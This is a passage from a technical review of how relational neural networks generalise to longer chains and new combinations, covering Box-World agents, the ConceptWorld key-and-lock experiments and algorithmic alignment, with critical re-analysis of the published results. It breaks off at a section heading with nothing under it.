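Training levels had solutions of one to four boxes and up to four distractor branches. These branches were one box long in one version of the task and three boxes long in the other. The table shows the percentage of levels that each agent solved.

| Levels | Relational agent | Control agent |
|---|---|---|
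| As in training | Over 98 | Under 75 |
| Solutions of 6 boxes | Over 88 | 5 |
| Solutions of 8 boxes | Over 88 | 0 |
| Solutions of 10 boxes | Over 88 | 0 |
| Key-lock combinations never needed in training | 97 | 13 |

Longer levels give an agent more chances to make a mistake. If an agent handles each box correctly with the same probability p, independently of the others, it solves a level of n boxes with probability pⁿ. If the four training lengths were equally common, a success rate of 98 per cent in training implies a p of about 0.992, which predicts 92 per cent success at ten boxes. The relational agent's result is not far from this, so each extra box seems to have been about as easy for it as the earlier ones.

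The same calculation fails for the control. A training score of 75 per cent implies a p of about 0.89, which predicts 50 per cent at six boxes, yet the control solved only 5 per cent. Errors accumulating at the usual rate can't explain so large a drop, so longer levels must have made the control's individual decisions worse.

The last row of the table is closer to a test of systematicity, the ability to combine familiar parts in new ways. Its combinations of key and lock had appeared in training, but only on distractor branches, where opening the first box lost the agent a point and ended the level. The control may have learned to avoid them, so its 13 per cent does not necessarily mean that it failed to recognise a match. The relational agent's 97 per cent is more informative, because it used the combinations correctly even though they had never led to the gem before.

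Zambaldi and colleagues also tested both designs on seven StarCraft II mini-games. The relational agent scored higher than the control on five, the same on one and lower on one.

### The game performs much of the recursion

A valid chain is defined recursively, so a key followed by a matching lock and then a solution is also a solution. When the agent opens the first box and picks up its contents, the game removes the lock and shows the new key in the corner. This leaves a Box-World level whose solution is one box shorter.

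If T stands for the rules of the game, which turn a situation and a move into the next situation, the agent's progress is

s₁ = T(s₀, π(s₀)), s₂ = T(s₁, π(s₁)), s₃ = T(s₂, π(s₂)), …

where π(s) is now the move that the agent chooses in situation s. The same network runs at every step, and its input already includes the consequences of its previous move. This loop fits the definition of a compositional mechanism, since it feeds each result into the next step for as long as the level lasts. But half of the loop lies outside the network.

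The Box-World agent has no memory and doesn't need one, because opened locks disappear and the held key is always visible. If a level's solution is ten boxes long, the agent has four left after opening six, and it trained on solutions of that length. The remaining solution is longer than any in training only during the first six boxes. Even then, the room need not be unusually crowded, because a training level could contain 16 boxes (a four-box solution plus four distractor branches of three boxes each), more than a ten-box solution without distractors.

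The control had the same help from the game and still failed, so the loop is not enough without a network that makes each decision reliably. The experiment is therefore good evidence that relational structure improves single decisions, but much weaker evidence that the relational network itself can follow a chain of any length.

Klinger and colleagues ran a better test of the network by removing the help the game provides and having networks judge a whole chain from one still image.

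### How far ahead must the agent look?

The game updates the scene only after a move, so at a fork the agent has to work out where each choice leads before it moves. Suppose the agent holds a blue key and the room contains two boxes with blue locks. The first box contains a red key and the second a green key. The room also has a red lock but no green one. The agent needs only one search, for a green lock, to find that the second box is a dead end.

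If the solution continues for another eight boxes beyond the red lock, the agent can still choose between the two blue locks with the same search, because the later boxes don't affect that choice. At the next fork, it can make another short search in the updated scene.

A longer distractor branch is different. Suppose the green key opens a box with an orange key, the orange key opens a box with a pink key, and there is no pink lock. The agent now has to search for a green lock, an orange lock and a pink lock before it can rule out the second box. It could also follow the other branch until it finds the gem, if that takes fewer searches. For a fork between two branches, the number of searches in a row is therefore

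min(d, r − 1)

where d is the length of the distractor branch and r is the number of boxes left on the solution path, including the one in question. The table gives this number for a fork at the start of a level.

| Solution length | Length of distractor branch | Searches in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 9 | 9 |

Going from four boxes to ten requires no extra lookahead if the distractor branches stay at three boxes or fewer. Only the last row goes beyond what the training levels could require.

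Zambaldi and colleagues report the solution lengths in their test, but not the number or length of the distractor branches or whether the branching was forward or backward. If the branching was backward, or if there were no distractor branches, the agent could have solved the levels by always opening the matching lock. If the test kept the training settings with forward branching, the agent needed at most three searches at each fork. Either way, the result would show that the agent can make a familiar decision more times in a row, without requiring deeper reasoning within any one decision. A test of deeper reasoning would have to lengthen both the solution and the distractor branches, because if only the branches grew, the agent could still find the gem within three searches.

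The number of attention blocks the agent needed fits this analysis. One block was enough for top performance when distractor branches were one box long, but branches of three boxes required more. In one round of attention, the entity for a box can receive information about whether any lock matches the box's contents. In a second round, it can receive the information that the next box's entity received in the first. After three rounds, information about a missing pink lock can reach the box with the green key.

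The shared weights make this a compositional mechanism inside the network, but it is limited because the number of rounds is fixed before training. One could run extra rounds on longer branches without adding weights, but Zambaldi and colleagues report no such test. Their control also used a different module, and they do not say that its blocks shared weights, so the comparison does not separate the effect of relating distant objects from that of repeating the same operation.

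### When a shallow network is enough

In *What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?*, Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues (2023) separated the effect of the number of layers from that of relational design. All their networks were relational and shared the same general design, and only the number of layers differed within each task. They proved results about how many layers a task requires and ran three experiments in which networks trained on small problems and were tested on larger ones. The inputs listed objects and relations directly, so the networks did not have to find objects in pixels.

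The first task is similar to Box-World with short distractor branches. The agent picks an object of type A, then a B that matches it, then a C that matches the B. Before it picks an A, it has to find a matching B that itself has a matching C. This takes two steps of lookahead however many objects there are. A one-layer network succeeded 20 per cent of the time with ten objects and never with 50, while a two-layer network always succeeded.

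In the second task, trucks travel between cities on one-way roads. A wrong turn can make the destination unreachable, and longer routes require more lookahead. The networks trained on maps with fewer than ten cities. One network always had three layers, and another had n/5 + 1 layers for n cities, or 11 layers for 50 cities.

The third task is to clear a given block by removing the blocks stacked on top of it. As before, one network had three layers and the other had more layers for larger problems, here n/10 + 3 for n blocks. The table compares the two tasks.

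| Task and measure | Layers | 10 objects | 30 objects | 50 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks, success rate | Always 3 | 100% | 30% | 23% |
| Trucks, success rate | More for larger maps | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Blocks, average moves | Always 3 | 2.9 | 10.2 | 15.7 |
| Blocks, average moves | More for more blocks | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.5 |

Both block-stacking networks succeeded every time, but with 50 blocks the shallow one needed more than four times as many moves as the deeper one. It could make up for shallow reasoning with extra moves because it didn't have to plan the whole sequence. Even an agent that drops free blocks onto the table at random will eventually clear the right one. In the truck task, extra moves can't make up for mistakes in this way, and a relational network with a fixed number of layers failed on larger maps.

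In Box-World, each correct move shortens the problem, as in block stacking, but opening the wrong box can't be undone, like taking the wrong one-way road. An agent with a fixed number of layers can therefore solve puzzles with long solutions, but will probably fail once the distractor branches become too long.

### PrediNet and relational memory as the agent's module

Kucuksubasi and Surer (2020), in *Relational-Grid-World*, replaced self-attention with PrediNet in a Box-World agent. They trained both versions on three small set-ups: a single box, a single box with one distractor, and a solution of two boxes without distractors. PrediNet was briefly ahead early in training, but self-attention overtook it and finished with a higher success rate in all three. The gap was smaller in a second game they designed.

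PrediNet had four heads in these experiments, so it could compare only four pairs of entities at a time. Kucuksubasi and Surer suggest instead that PrediNet scored lower because self-attention learns separate keys as well as separate queries for each head, and can therefore use more information about the scene. They also found that training failed when they replaced PrediNet's differences with absolute or squared differences, so the sign of a difference seems to matter as well as its size.

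Limited hardware restricted training to around 18,000 episodes, and every agent in the comparison had a relational module. No level had more than two boxes, so the comparison also gives no evidence about longer solutions. It does show that PrediNet can learn to play the simplest versions of the game.

In the standard game the agent sees the whole room. Santoro, Faulkner and colleagues (2018), in *Relational recurrent neural networks*, let it see only the 5 by 5 pixels around it and the colour of its key, so it had to remember which boxes it had passed and relate them to one another in memory.

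Their module, the relational memory core, stores several vectors called memories. At each step it applies self-attention, taking queries from the memories and keys and values from both the memories and the new observation. This lets each memory take in information from the observation and the other memories without changing the number of memories. Gates like those in an LSTM control how much of each memory to keep. For Box-World, they used four memories and one round of attention per step.

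Training levels had solutions of one to five boxes and up to five distractor branches, each a single box long. After a billion steps, the relational agent solved 98 per cent of levels. A second agent solved 73 per cent. In place of the relational memory, it had a ConvLSTM, an LSTM whose memory is a grid of cells that it updates by convolution.

Both agents had a memory and ran once per move, so repetition over time can't explain the 25-point gap. But the ConvLSTM's grid matched the 5 by 5 view, which moves with the agent, and this may have made it harder to keep track of boxes that were out of sight. Santoro and colleagues did not test either agent on longer solutions.

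Jiang and colleagues also tested a relational network on a simpler version of Box-World, with solutions of two boxes and one distractor branch of one box. Their graph network passed information between the cells of the room along links that represented spatial relations such as "left of" and "adjacent to". It clearly outperformed a CNN over 10 million training steps. The agents of Zambaldi and colleagues needed between 200 million and 1.4 billion steps, so this result is mainly evidence about how quickly a network learns.

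### Repetition without attention

An agent can also learn the full game with memory and repetition but no explicit relational module. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, stacked ConvLSTMs and ran the stack several times before each move. If iₜ is the encoded image at step t and sₜ is the network's memory, the update with three repeats is

sₜ = f( f( f(sₜ₋₁, iₜ), iₜ ), iₜ )

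where f is the whole stack, with the same weights each time. The researchers called this design DRC, for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. Their main version had three modules in the stack and three repeats.

DRC was trained on Box-World with solutions of up to four boxes and distractor branches of three. After 200 million steps, it solved about 80 per cent of levels. The best ResNet, which had a similar number of weights, solved about 50 per cent, and the relational method of Zambaldi and colleagues solved fewer than 10 per cent. The relational method eventually learned the task, and several methods came close to perfect, including DRC after a billion steps.

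A relational module is therefore not necessary for Box-World at the lengths used in training, and it is not always the fastest way to learn. The result also makes the original control look rather weak, because its failure to pass 75 per cent shows the limits of one family of convolutional agents, not of all networks without attention. Guez and colleagues did not test longer solutions in Box-World, so it is unknown whether DRC would also solve levels with ten boxes.

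They did run a similar test in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets. The main version trained on levels with four boxes, and its success rate fell by only 3.5 per cent on levels with seven. The success rate of a smaller version, with one module run once, fell by 18.5 per cent. However, the two versions differ in both depth and repetition, and on ordinary Sokoban levels a stack of nine different modules eventually did about as well as three modules run three times. Extra depth may therefore have mattered as much as reusing the same weights.

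Another Sokoban experiment measured how much repeated computation inside the network helps when the room does not change. Guez and colleagues forced trained agents to make up to ten idle moves at the start of each level, so the agents received the same image each time and could only continue their own computation. Success on levels of medium difficulty rose by about 5 per cent, while an agent with an ordinary LSTM did not improve. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports a similar effect in a newly trained DRC agent. The benefit of eight idle steps appeared within the first 70 million training steps, then kept growing on hard levels but shrank on medium ones.

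## Can the networks judge a whole key-and-lock chain from one image?

None of the five networks that Klinger and colleagues tested could tell valid chains from broken ones when the chains were longer than those in training. The networks had to judge the whole chain from a single still image, without the game updating the scene after each move. WReN, which the researchers rank first, accepted about 90 per cent of the valid five-link chains and about the same share of the broken ones.

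### How ConceptWorld draws its images

ConceptWorld is a program that generates images from definitions in a logical language. A concept is a property of one object or a relation between two, and an object is either a coloured point on a grid or a list of smaller objects. Simple concepts, such as "red" or "one point east of", apply to points, and a designer combines them into larger concepts. An f-pentomino is defined as five points that meet certain conditions on position and colour. The concept "an f-pentomino west of a z-pentomino" then needs only three conditions: one part is an f-pentomino, the other is a z-pentomino, and every point of the first is west of every point of the second.

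The generator draws an image by splitting the whole object into the parts named in its definition, placing them so that the required relations hold, and repeating this for each part until only points are left. The images are 32 by 32 pixels and use five colours (blue, red, green, yellow and white).

Definitions can be recursive. In logical notation, the two-clause definition of a valid chain becomes

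solution(s) ≡ [s = (g) ∧ gem(g)] ∨ [s = (k, l) :: r ∧ unlocks(k, l) ∧ solution(r)]

where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and (k, l) :: r is a list that starts with k and l and continues with r.

### Five networks and one measure

Klinger and colleagues compared an MLP, a CNN with two convolutional layers, a ResNet, WReN and PrediNet. They chose settings and removed part of the ResNet to give every network between 400,000 and 600,000 weights. Each score is the average of ten training runs that differed only in their random seed. After the first experiment, they used only a ResNet pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

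They report F1 scores instead of accuracy. For a given class, precision P is the share of the network's answers naming that class that are correct, and recall R is the share of the class's images that the network finds. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a network finds 80 of 100 valid chains but also labels 40 broken ones as valid. Its recall is 0.8, its precision is 80/120, or 0.67, and its F1 is 0.73. A perfect network has an F1 of 1. Guessing evenly among c equally common classes gives a precision, recall and F1 of 1/c on each class.

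### Rows of coloured squares

In the first experiment, each image showed a horizontal row of 2 by 2 squares, and the network had to classify the row as all red, all blue or mixed. Training rows had one or two squares, and test rows had three, five or seven. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the three classes, except in the last column, which gives the scores for mixed rows of seven squares.

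| Network | 3 squares | 5 squares | 7 squares | 7 squares, mixed rows only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, pre-trained | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| ResNet, from scratch | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| WReN | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| CNN | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.05 |
| PrediNet | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| MLP | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

Klinger and colleagues think the MLP just averaged the colours of the pixels, and its scores fit this. A network that never answers "mixed" and divides the mixed rows evenly between red and blue scores 0.8 on red, 0.8 on blue and 0 on mixed, an average of 0.53. PrediNet's average had fallen to the same level by the time rows had seven squares. WReN coped with longer rows better than the plain CNN, but the best network had no relational bias.

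The falling scores don't establish the researchers' conclusion that no network had learned a recursive rule. Hupkes and colleagues point out that longer inputs give a model more opportunities for error, and they found longer sequences harder even when their length was within the range seen in training. The task also doesn't require a recursive rule. Every image shows a proper row, so a network only has to detect whether there is any red and whether there is any blue, and can ignore the order and number of the squares.

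### Valid and broken chains

The second experiment uses keys and locks. Each key, lock or gem is a 2 by 2 square, and the colours and layout of the boxes follow the game. The network had to classify images as valid chains, broken chains or lone squares. It trained on 3,000 images, 1,000 of lone squares and 2,000 of chains one or two links long, with 500 valid and 500 broken chains at each length. The test used chains of three and five links, with 500 images of each class. The table gives F1 scores.

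| Network | Valid, 3 links | Broken, 3 links | Valid, 5 links | Broken, 5 links | Lone square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WReN | 0.584 | 0.379 | 0.642 | 0.154 | 0.986 |
| CNN | 0.465 | 0.439 | 0.447 | 0.412 | 1.000 |
| MLP | 0.447 | 0.456 | 0.441 | 0.447 | 0.901 |
| PrediNet | 0.361 | 0.416 | 0.368 | 0.398 | 0.551 |
| ResNet, pre-trained | 0.301 | 0.427 | 0.303 | 0.411 | 0.999 |

Klinger and colleagues write that WReN performed best, "although not far from random", and take its lead over ResNet as a sign that WReN made better use of its relational bias. Averaged over all three classes, WReN led at three links, with 0.65 to the CNN's 0.63, but at five links it scored 0.59, behind both the CNN (0.62) and the MLP (0.60). These averages include the lone squares, which involve no chain.

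Half of the chains are valid, so tossing a fair coin for each one would give a precision, recall and F1 of 0.5 on both of the classes that involve chains. No network's average F1 over these two classes reached 0.5 at either chain length. The highest averages were WReN's 0.48 at three links and the MLP's 0.44 at five.

An average below 0.5 doesn't mean that a network was wrong more often than the coin, because F1 also falls when the answers are lopsided. Suppose a biased coin gives the answer "valid" with probability q, whatever the image shows. Its precision on valid chains is still 0.5 but its recall is q, so

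F1(valid) = q / (q + 0.5)

F1(broken) = (1 − q) / (1.5 − q)

With the right choice of q, these formulas reproduce WReN's scores almost exactly.

| | Valid | Broken | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Coin that gives "valid" 70% of the time | 0.583 | 0.375 | 0.479 |
| WReN, 3 links | 0.584 | 0.379 | 0.482 |
| Coin that gives "valid" 90% of the time | 0.643 | 0.167 | 0.405 |
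| WReN, 5 links | 0.642 | 0.154 | 0.398 |

On five-link chains, the published counts, averaged over the ten runs, show that WReN labelled 451 of about 499 valid chains as valid, but also 450 of about 499 broken ones. It was therefore right on 500 of 998 chains, or 50.1 per cent. Its score on valid chains rose between three and five links only because it answered "valid" more often. Its lead over ResNet on valid chains is thus very weak evidence that its relational bias helped.

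PrediNet scored only 0.551 on lone squares, although these were no different in the test from those in training. It had not properly learned even the easiest class, so its failure on long chains can't be blamed on their length. The published tables also give no scores for new chains of one or two links, so it is unclear how well any of the networks had learned short chains before they were tested on longer ones.

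### Does the task require recursion?

In the main text, a broken chain is one that contains, somewhere along it, a key that opens no lock. The formal definition in the appendix is narrower:

distractor(s) ≡ s = (k₁, l₁) :: (k₂, l₂) :: r ∧ unlocks(k₁, l₁) ∧ locks(l₁, k₂) ∧ ¬unlocks(k₂, l₂) ∧ solution(r)

Here ¬ means "not". The first key opens the first lock, that lock guards the second key, the second key does not fit the second lock, and the rest is a valid chain. The break is therefore always at the second key. The researchers must have used other definitions too, since a broken chain of one link has no second key, and they label this definition "distractor position 2". But if all the longer chains broke at the second key, a network could judge every test image correctly, whatever the chain's length, by checking only the first two links. That shortcut would fail on chains that break later.

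Even if the breaks came at different places, a network could judge the chain by counting, without recursion. A valid chain of n links contains 2n + 1 squares and n pairs of matching colours, while a broken one has the same number of squares but only n − 1 matching pairs. The network can find all the matches in a single round of comparison, then check whether there are enough for the number of squares.

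This method works if each link and the gem all have different colours. A five-link chain would need six colours, but ConceptWorld has only five. In the longest chains, some squares that do not belong together must therefore share a colour, though this need not happen in the training images. These accidental matches could make five-link chains harder to judge for reasons unrelated to their depth.

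Two training lengths may not be enough to determine the rule. For example, a network might count matches and accept a chain if the count exceeds a cut-off that depends on the chain's length.

| Links | Matches if valid | Matches if broken | Cut-offs that give the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Between 0 and 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | Between 1 and 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | Between 2 and 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | Between 4 and 5 |

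Training covers only the first two rows. A network with cut-offs of 0.9 and 1.1 makes no mistakes on them. If its cut-off keeps rising by 0.2 per link, it reaches 1.3 at three links and 1.7 at five. The network then accepts a broken three-link chain with two matches, and accepts a broken five-link chain with four matches by a wider margin. WReN erred in this direction, answering "valid" more often for longer chains. It may have learned a rule of this kind, although the scores alone cannot confirm it.

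The networks thus failed at a task they could have solved without recursion, which makes the result weaker evidence that they needed a compositional mechanism.

### Patterns at twice the size

The third experiment tested substitutivity with red and blue patterns. In training, each pattern was a 2 by 2 square of single points, all blue, all red, striped or checkered. In the test, each point became a 2 by 2 square of the same colour, doubling the pattern's width and height. The relational networks did worst. With four classes, even guessing would score 0.25 on each.

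| Network | All blue | All red | Stripes | Checkerboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| CNN | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| ResNet, pre-trained | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| WReN | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| PrediNet | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The MLP's perfect scores on plain squares do not mean that it had learned how patterns scale. It labelled 178 checkerboards correctly and 171 as stripes, and it labelled 183 striped patterns correctly and 166 as checkerboards, so it could evidently tell a mixture of colours from a single colour but not one arrangement from another. The CNN's scores on the two arrangements are slightly better than random guessing would achieve, even if the guesses favoured one arrangement. Klinger and colleagues nevertheless conclude that no network generalised to the larger stripes and checkerboards.

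WReN and PrediNet could make little use of their relational bias here. The larger patterns are only 4 pixels wide, while PrediNet's convolution used windows 12 pixels wide and each cell of WReN's feature map covered a patch of 8 by 8 pixels. A whole pattern therefore often fits inside one cell. When it does, a module that compares cells cannot detect the relations between the pattern's four parts, so the convolutional layers have to detect them.

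The experiment also mixes two kinds of generalisation. Klinger and colleagues class it as substitutivity, which by their definition keeps the depth of composition the same. But a square made of squares has one more level than a square made of points, so the test also involves some productivity.

### New shapes in familiar pairs

Relational networks did better in the fourth experiment. It used two types of element:

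- Type 1 is a red square or an f-pentomino.
- Type 2 is a blue square or a z-pentomino.

The colour of a pentomino does not matter. The networks trained on single elements of both types and on pairs of squares, which were two red, two blue or one of each. They had to sort the images into five classes: type 1, type 2, a pair of type 1, a pair of type 2 and a mixed pair. In the test, pentominoes replaced one or both squares in a pair.

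This experiment is closer than the previous one to the original meaning of substitutivity, which concerns synonyms. Red squares and f-pentominoes look different but have the same label in training, so they are something like synonyms. *A Survey on Compositional Learning of AI Models* (Sinha, Premsri and Kordjamshidi, 2024) lists substitutivity among the less explored aspects of composition.

Klinger and colleagues suspected that learning the types and the pairs at the same time might be too hard, so they also tried a curriculum that trained the networks on single elements for 20 passes through the data before introducing the pairs. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the three classes of pair. Guessing evenly among all five classes would score 0.2.

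| Network | One substitution | One, with curriculum | Two substitutions | Two, with curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrediNet | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| WReN | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| MLP | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| CNN | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ResNet, pre-trained | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

Without the curriculum, PrediNet and WReN came first and second on pairs with one substitution and with two. Their scores were low, but these relational networks still did better than plain ones despite having no compositional mechanism. This counts against the stronger reading of the researchers' suspicion.

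ResNet's errors show why the plain networks failed. ResNet recognised single elements almost perfectly, but it labelled 383 of about 400 type 1 pairs with one substitution as a single type 1 element. In training, every image with a pentomino showed only one element, so a network could treat any pentomino as a sign of a single element without making training errors. The training images for the keys and locks also allowed a rule that failed in the test.

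Klinger and colleagues report that the curriculum made every network worse except ResNet, which "improved slightly", and suggest that a curriculum does not help without a compositional mechanism. Their description is right for single elements, where PrediNet's and WReN's scores fell, but their results for pairs are different. With two substitutions, both relational networks improved on all three classes of pair. PrediNet's average nearly doubled and WReN's tripled, although both remained below chance. ResNet's average on pairs with one substitution rose from 0.09 to 0.31, which is more than a slight improvement. ResNet also lacks a compositional mechanism, so the suggestion does not fit these results well.

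### Were the relational networks fairly tested?

The PrediNet in these experiments was much smaller than the original. It had two heads and two relations, so its output contained 2 × (2 + 4) = 12 numbers, compared with 640 for the published version. Two heads can compare two pairs of cells, but a five-link chain has five keys to match with five locks. Shanahan and colleagues had found that PrediNet did worse when they halved the number of heads to 16 and doubled the number of relations to keep its size the same. Klinger and colleagues tuned several settings by random search, but they do not list the number of heads or relations among them.

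PrediNet's input layer was a poor match for the images too. Its single convolution, with a 12-pixel window that moved 6 pixels at a time, came from the Relations Game, where large objects sit on a 3 by 3 grid. ConceptWorld's squares are 2 pixels wide, so one window can contain several keys and locks. By the published settings, the convolution and the relational module together have fewer than 100,000 weights, so most of PrediNet's 400,000 or more must have been elsewhere, presumably in the MLP that followed.

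Training may also have been too short, which could explain why PrediNet did not even learn to recognise lone squares. The relational networks used a learning rate printed in the appendix as 1⁻⁵, presumably meaning 10⁻⁵, which is a hundredth of the default. In the key-and-lock experiment, PrediNet received at most about 4,700 updates, based on 3,000 images, batches of 64 and a limit of 100 passes through the data. The training method, Adam, usually changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each update, so few weights could have moved by more than 0.05 in total. In the Relations Game, PrediNet trained on 100,000 batches.

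WReN is harder to judge because Klinger and colleagues don't explain how they adapted it. The original WReN of Barrett and colleagues scores candidate answers by comparing nine separate panels, and it has no version for classifying single images. The most natural adaptation would be to treat the cells of a feature map as entities, as the Relation Network does. The published settings would give a 4 by 4 map, or 16 entities. But the settings also include two attention heads, which the original doesn't have. *Attention on Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2019) describes the lack of attention as a gap in WReN and proposes a new network to fill it. Either the settings contain a mistake or the network that Klinger and colleagues tested differed from WReN in a way they don't describe.

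### From poor results to a missing mechanism

Klinger and colleagues base their suspicion about relational bias on the first two experiments. In their conclusion, they state more firmly that networks do not generalise well in this setting without biases for both relations and composition.

Testing this requires four kinds of network: plain, relational, compositional, and both relational and compositional. If the claim is right, a relational bias should improve results much more with a compositional mechanism than without one. ConceptWorld's experiments include only the first two. Their results fit the claim, but it is also possible that the relational networks had poor settings or too little training, or that a compositional mechanism would not have helped either.

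The researchers name two possible starting points for a compositional network. One is the Compositional Recursive Learner, which solves a problem through a series of learned transformations, and the other is the Routing Network, which chooses the next module to apply at each step. They tested neither, and they note that such models are hard to train stably.

*Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices with Multi-Layer Relation Networks* (2020) offers some independent support for the idea that a single round of comparison limits WReN. It identifies the single round as one reason for WReN's suboptimal results on PGM and uses several layers of relations instead. However, PGM puzzles are no deeper in the test set than in training, so an improvement there would not show that extra layers help with longer chains.

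The four experiments show more convincingly that networks can fail to generalise than why they fail. Networks that fit short chains or familiar pairs often failed on slightly different ones, and a relational module did not reliably prevent this. The module helped with substituted shapes, hurt or made no difference with enlarged patterns, and had no clear effect on keys and locks.

### A later test with repetition

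No one appears to have published a replication of the four experiments, and later researchers have tended to build new tests. The closest in design is *COGITAO* (Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues, 2025), which generates tasks from 28 transformations of objects on a grid, such as moving, rotating or mirroring them. A network receives a grid and a list of transformations and has to produce the resulting grid. In one setting, it trains on single transformations and sequences of two, then has to carry out sequences of three.

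These experiments avoid several weaknesses of the key-and-lock test. The order of the transformations matters, so counting them is not enough. Each experiment has 100,000 training examples, and the researchers test every network on 1,000 new examples of the familiar kind and 1,000 of the unfamiliar kind. They also repeat each setting with five selections of transformations, in case some are easier to combine than others.

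One of the networks that Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues tested is a Transformer that applies the same self-attention layer repeatedly and learns when to stop. They report that their networks did well on familiar kinds of example but consistently failed on new combinations, and that making the networks larger did not help much. A built-in means of repetition therefore does not guarantee generalisation. But they did not test WReN or PrediNet, and their task is to transform objects rather than judge relations between them, so the combination that Klinger and colleagues had in mind remained untested there too.

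## Why would one round of pairwise comparison fail on longer chains?

A single round of comparison can establish which key fits which lock, but the MLP that comes afterwards has to follow the chain. Learning theory suggests that this makes the task harder to learn, though a wide enough network with one round can still represent the right answer for every chain up to a given size.

### Algorithmic alignment

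In *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2019) compare reasoning to running an algorithm. They argue that a network needs fewer training examples if each of its modules has to learn only one simple step of an algorithm for the task. They call this match between network and algorithm *algorithmic alignment*. If an algorithm repeats a step in a loop, a network with the loop built into its architecture needs to learn only the step, while an MLP must learn the entire loop.

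Let C(f) be the smallest number of training examples from which a module learns the function f to within an error ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. A network with n modules aligns with a task at level M if one can replace its modules with functions f₁ to fₙ so that the network performs the task, and

n · maxᵢ C(fᵢ) ≤ M

A small M means good alignment. A single complicated step is enough to make M large.

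Xu and colleagues prove that a network aligned at level M can learn the task from M examples, with an error and a failure probability of the same order as ε and δ. The proof makes three assumptions:

- A small change in a module's training inputs makes only a small difference to the function it learns.
- The modules train one after another, and each receives the correct result of its own step as a label.
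- A small change in the input of a learned function makes only a small difference to its output.

The second assumption is unrealistic because a network normally receives only the final answer. The theorem also assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution, so it gives no guarantee for chains longer than those in training.

A corollary applies the theorem to a simple sum over pairs, Σᵢ,ⱼ (Xᵢ − Xⱼ)², where X₁ to X_ℓ describe ℓ objects. A network that applies one shared function to every pair has to learn (x − y)² only once. An MLP that receives all the objects together has to learn a separate copy for each pair, or about 600 copies for 25 objects. The bound on the number of examples is therefore larger for the MLP by a factor of order ℓ². The corollary formalises Santoro and colleagues' argument for sharing g, but both bounds are upper limits, so it does not prove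 that an MLP needs that many more examples.

The shared function belongs to a graph network that treats every pair of objects as connected. In round k, it computes

hᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ = Σⱼ MLP₁⁽ᵏ⁾( hᵢ⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾, hⱼ⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ )

where hᵢ⁽⁰⁾ is the original vector of object i. After the last round, it adds up the objects' vectors and passes the total to a second MLP. With only one round, this is the formula of the Relation Network, with MLP₁ as g and the second MLP as f.

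### Four tasks of increasing difficulty

Xu and colleagues tested the idea on four tasks. They tuned every network until it fitted its training examples perfectly, so differences in test accuracy reflect how well the networks generalised. One of the networks, Deep Sets, applies an MLP to each object separately, adds up the outputs and passes the total to another MLP, without comparing any objects.

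| Task | Generalised well | Generalised badly |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the highest and lowest value among 25 treasures | Deep Sets (96%), graph networks | MLP (9%) |
| Colours of the two treasures that are furthest apart | Graph networks (over 90%) | Deep Sets (21%) |
| Cheapest route to a given monster | Graph networks with four rounds (94%) and seven rounds (95%) | Graph networks with fewer than four rounds, Deep Sets, MLP |
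| Whether any subset of six numbers adds up to 0 | A network that checks every subset (98%) | All the others |

The MLP's failure on the first task depended on the order of the input. When the researchers sorted the treasures by value, its accuracy rose to 100 per cent, because it then only had to subtract the first value from the last.

The second task requires comparing pairs, which one round of message passing does directly. A distance between two objects can't be written as a sum of one term per object. Suppose d(x, y) = u(x) + u(y), where d(x, y) is 0 exactly when x and y are equal. Then u(x) + u(x) = d(x, x) = 0 for every x, so u is always 0 and every distance is 0, which is a contradiction. Deep Sets can still compute distances in its final MLP, but that MLP then has to learn to compare all the pairs.

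The third task is the closest to a chain of keys and locks. A player at level 0 has to defeat a particular monster out of ten, and may first defeat others to gain levels. Each move costs the distance travelled multiplied by the difference in level. The cheapest route follows from the Bellman–Ford algorithm, which repeats

distanceₖ(u) = minᵥ [ distanceₖ₋₁(v) + cost(v, u) ]

where distanceₖ(u) is the lowest cost of reaching u in at most k moves. The games required seven repetitions, yet four rounds of message passing were almost as good as seven. Xu and colleagues explain this with a faster algorithm that searches forwards from the player and backwards from the target, then joins the two halves in the middle.

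This explanation is plausible, but it shows a weakness of the theory, which is that a task may have several algorithms and it can be hard to know in advance which one a network will align with. Dudzik and Veličković (2022), in *Graph Neural Networks are Dynamic Programmers*, also object that the original paper used just one example, Bellman–Ford, to demonstrate the match between graph networks and dynamic programming, the family of methods that build a solution from solutions to smaller problems. In their more general account, both collect inputs, compute messages from them and combine the messages.

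The monster game is good evidence that too few rounds make a multi-step task harder to learn. When the training set grew from 40,000 to 80,000 games, the four-round network's accuracy rose by 23 per cent and Deep Sets' by 0.2 per cent. But the test routes were no longer than the training routes, so the experiment did not measure productivity.

### What one round can represent

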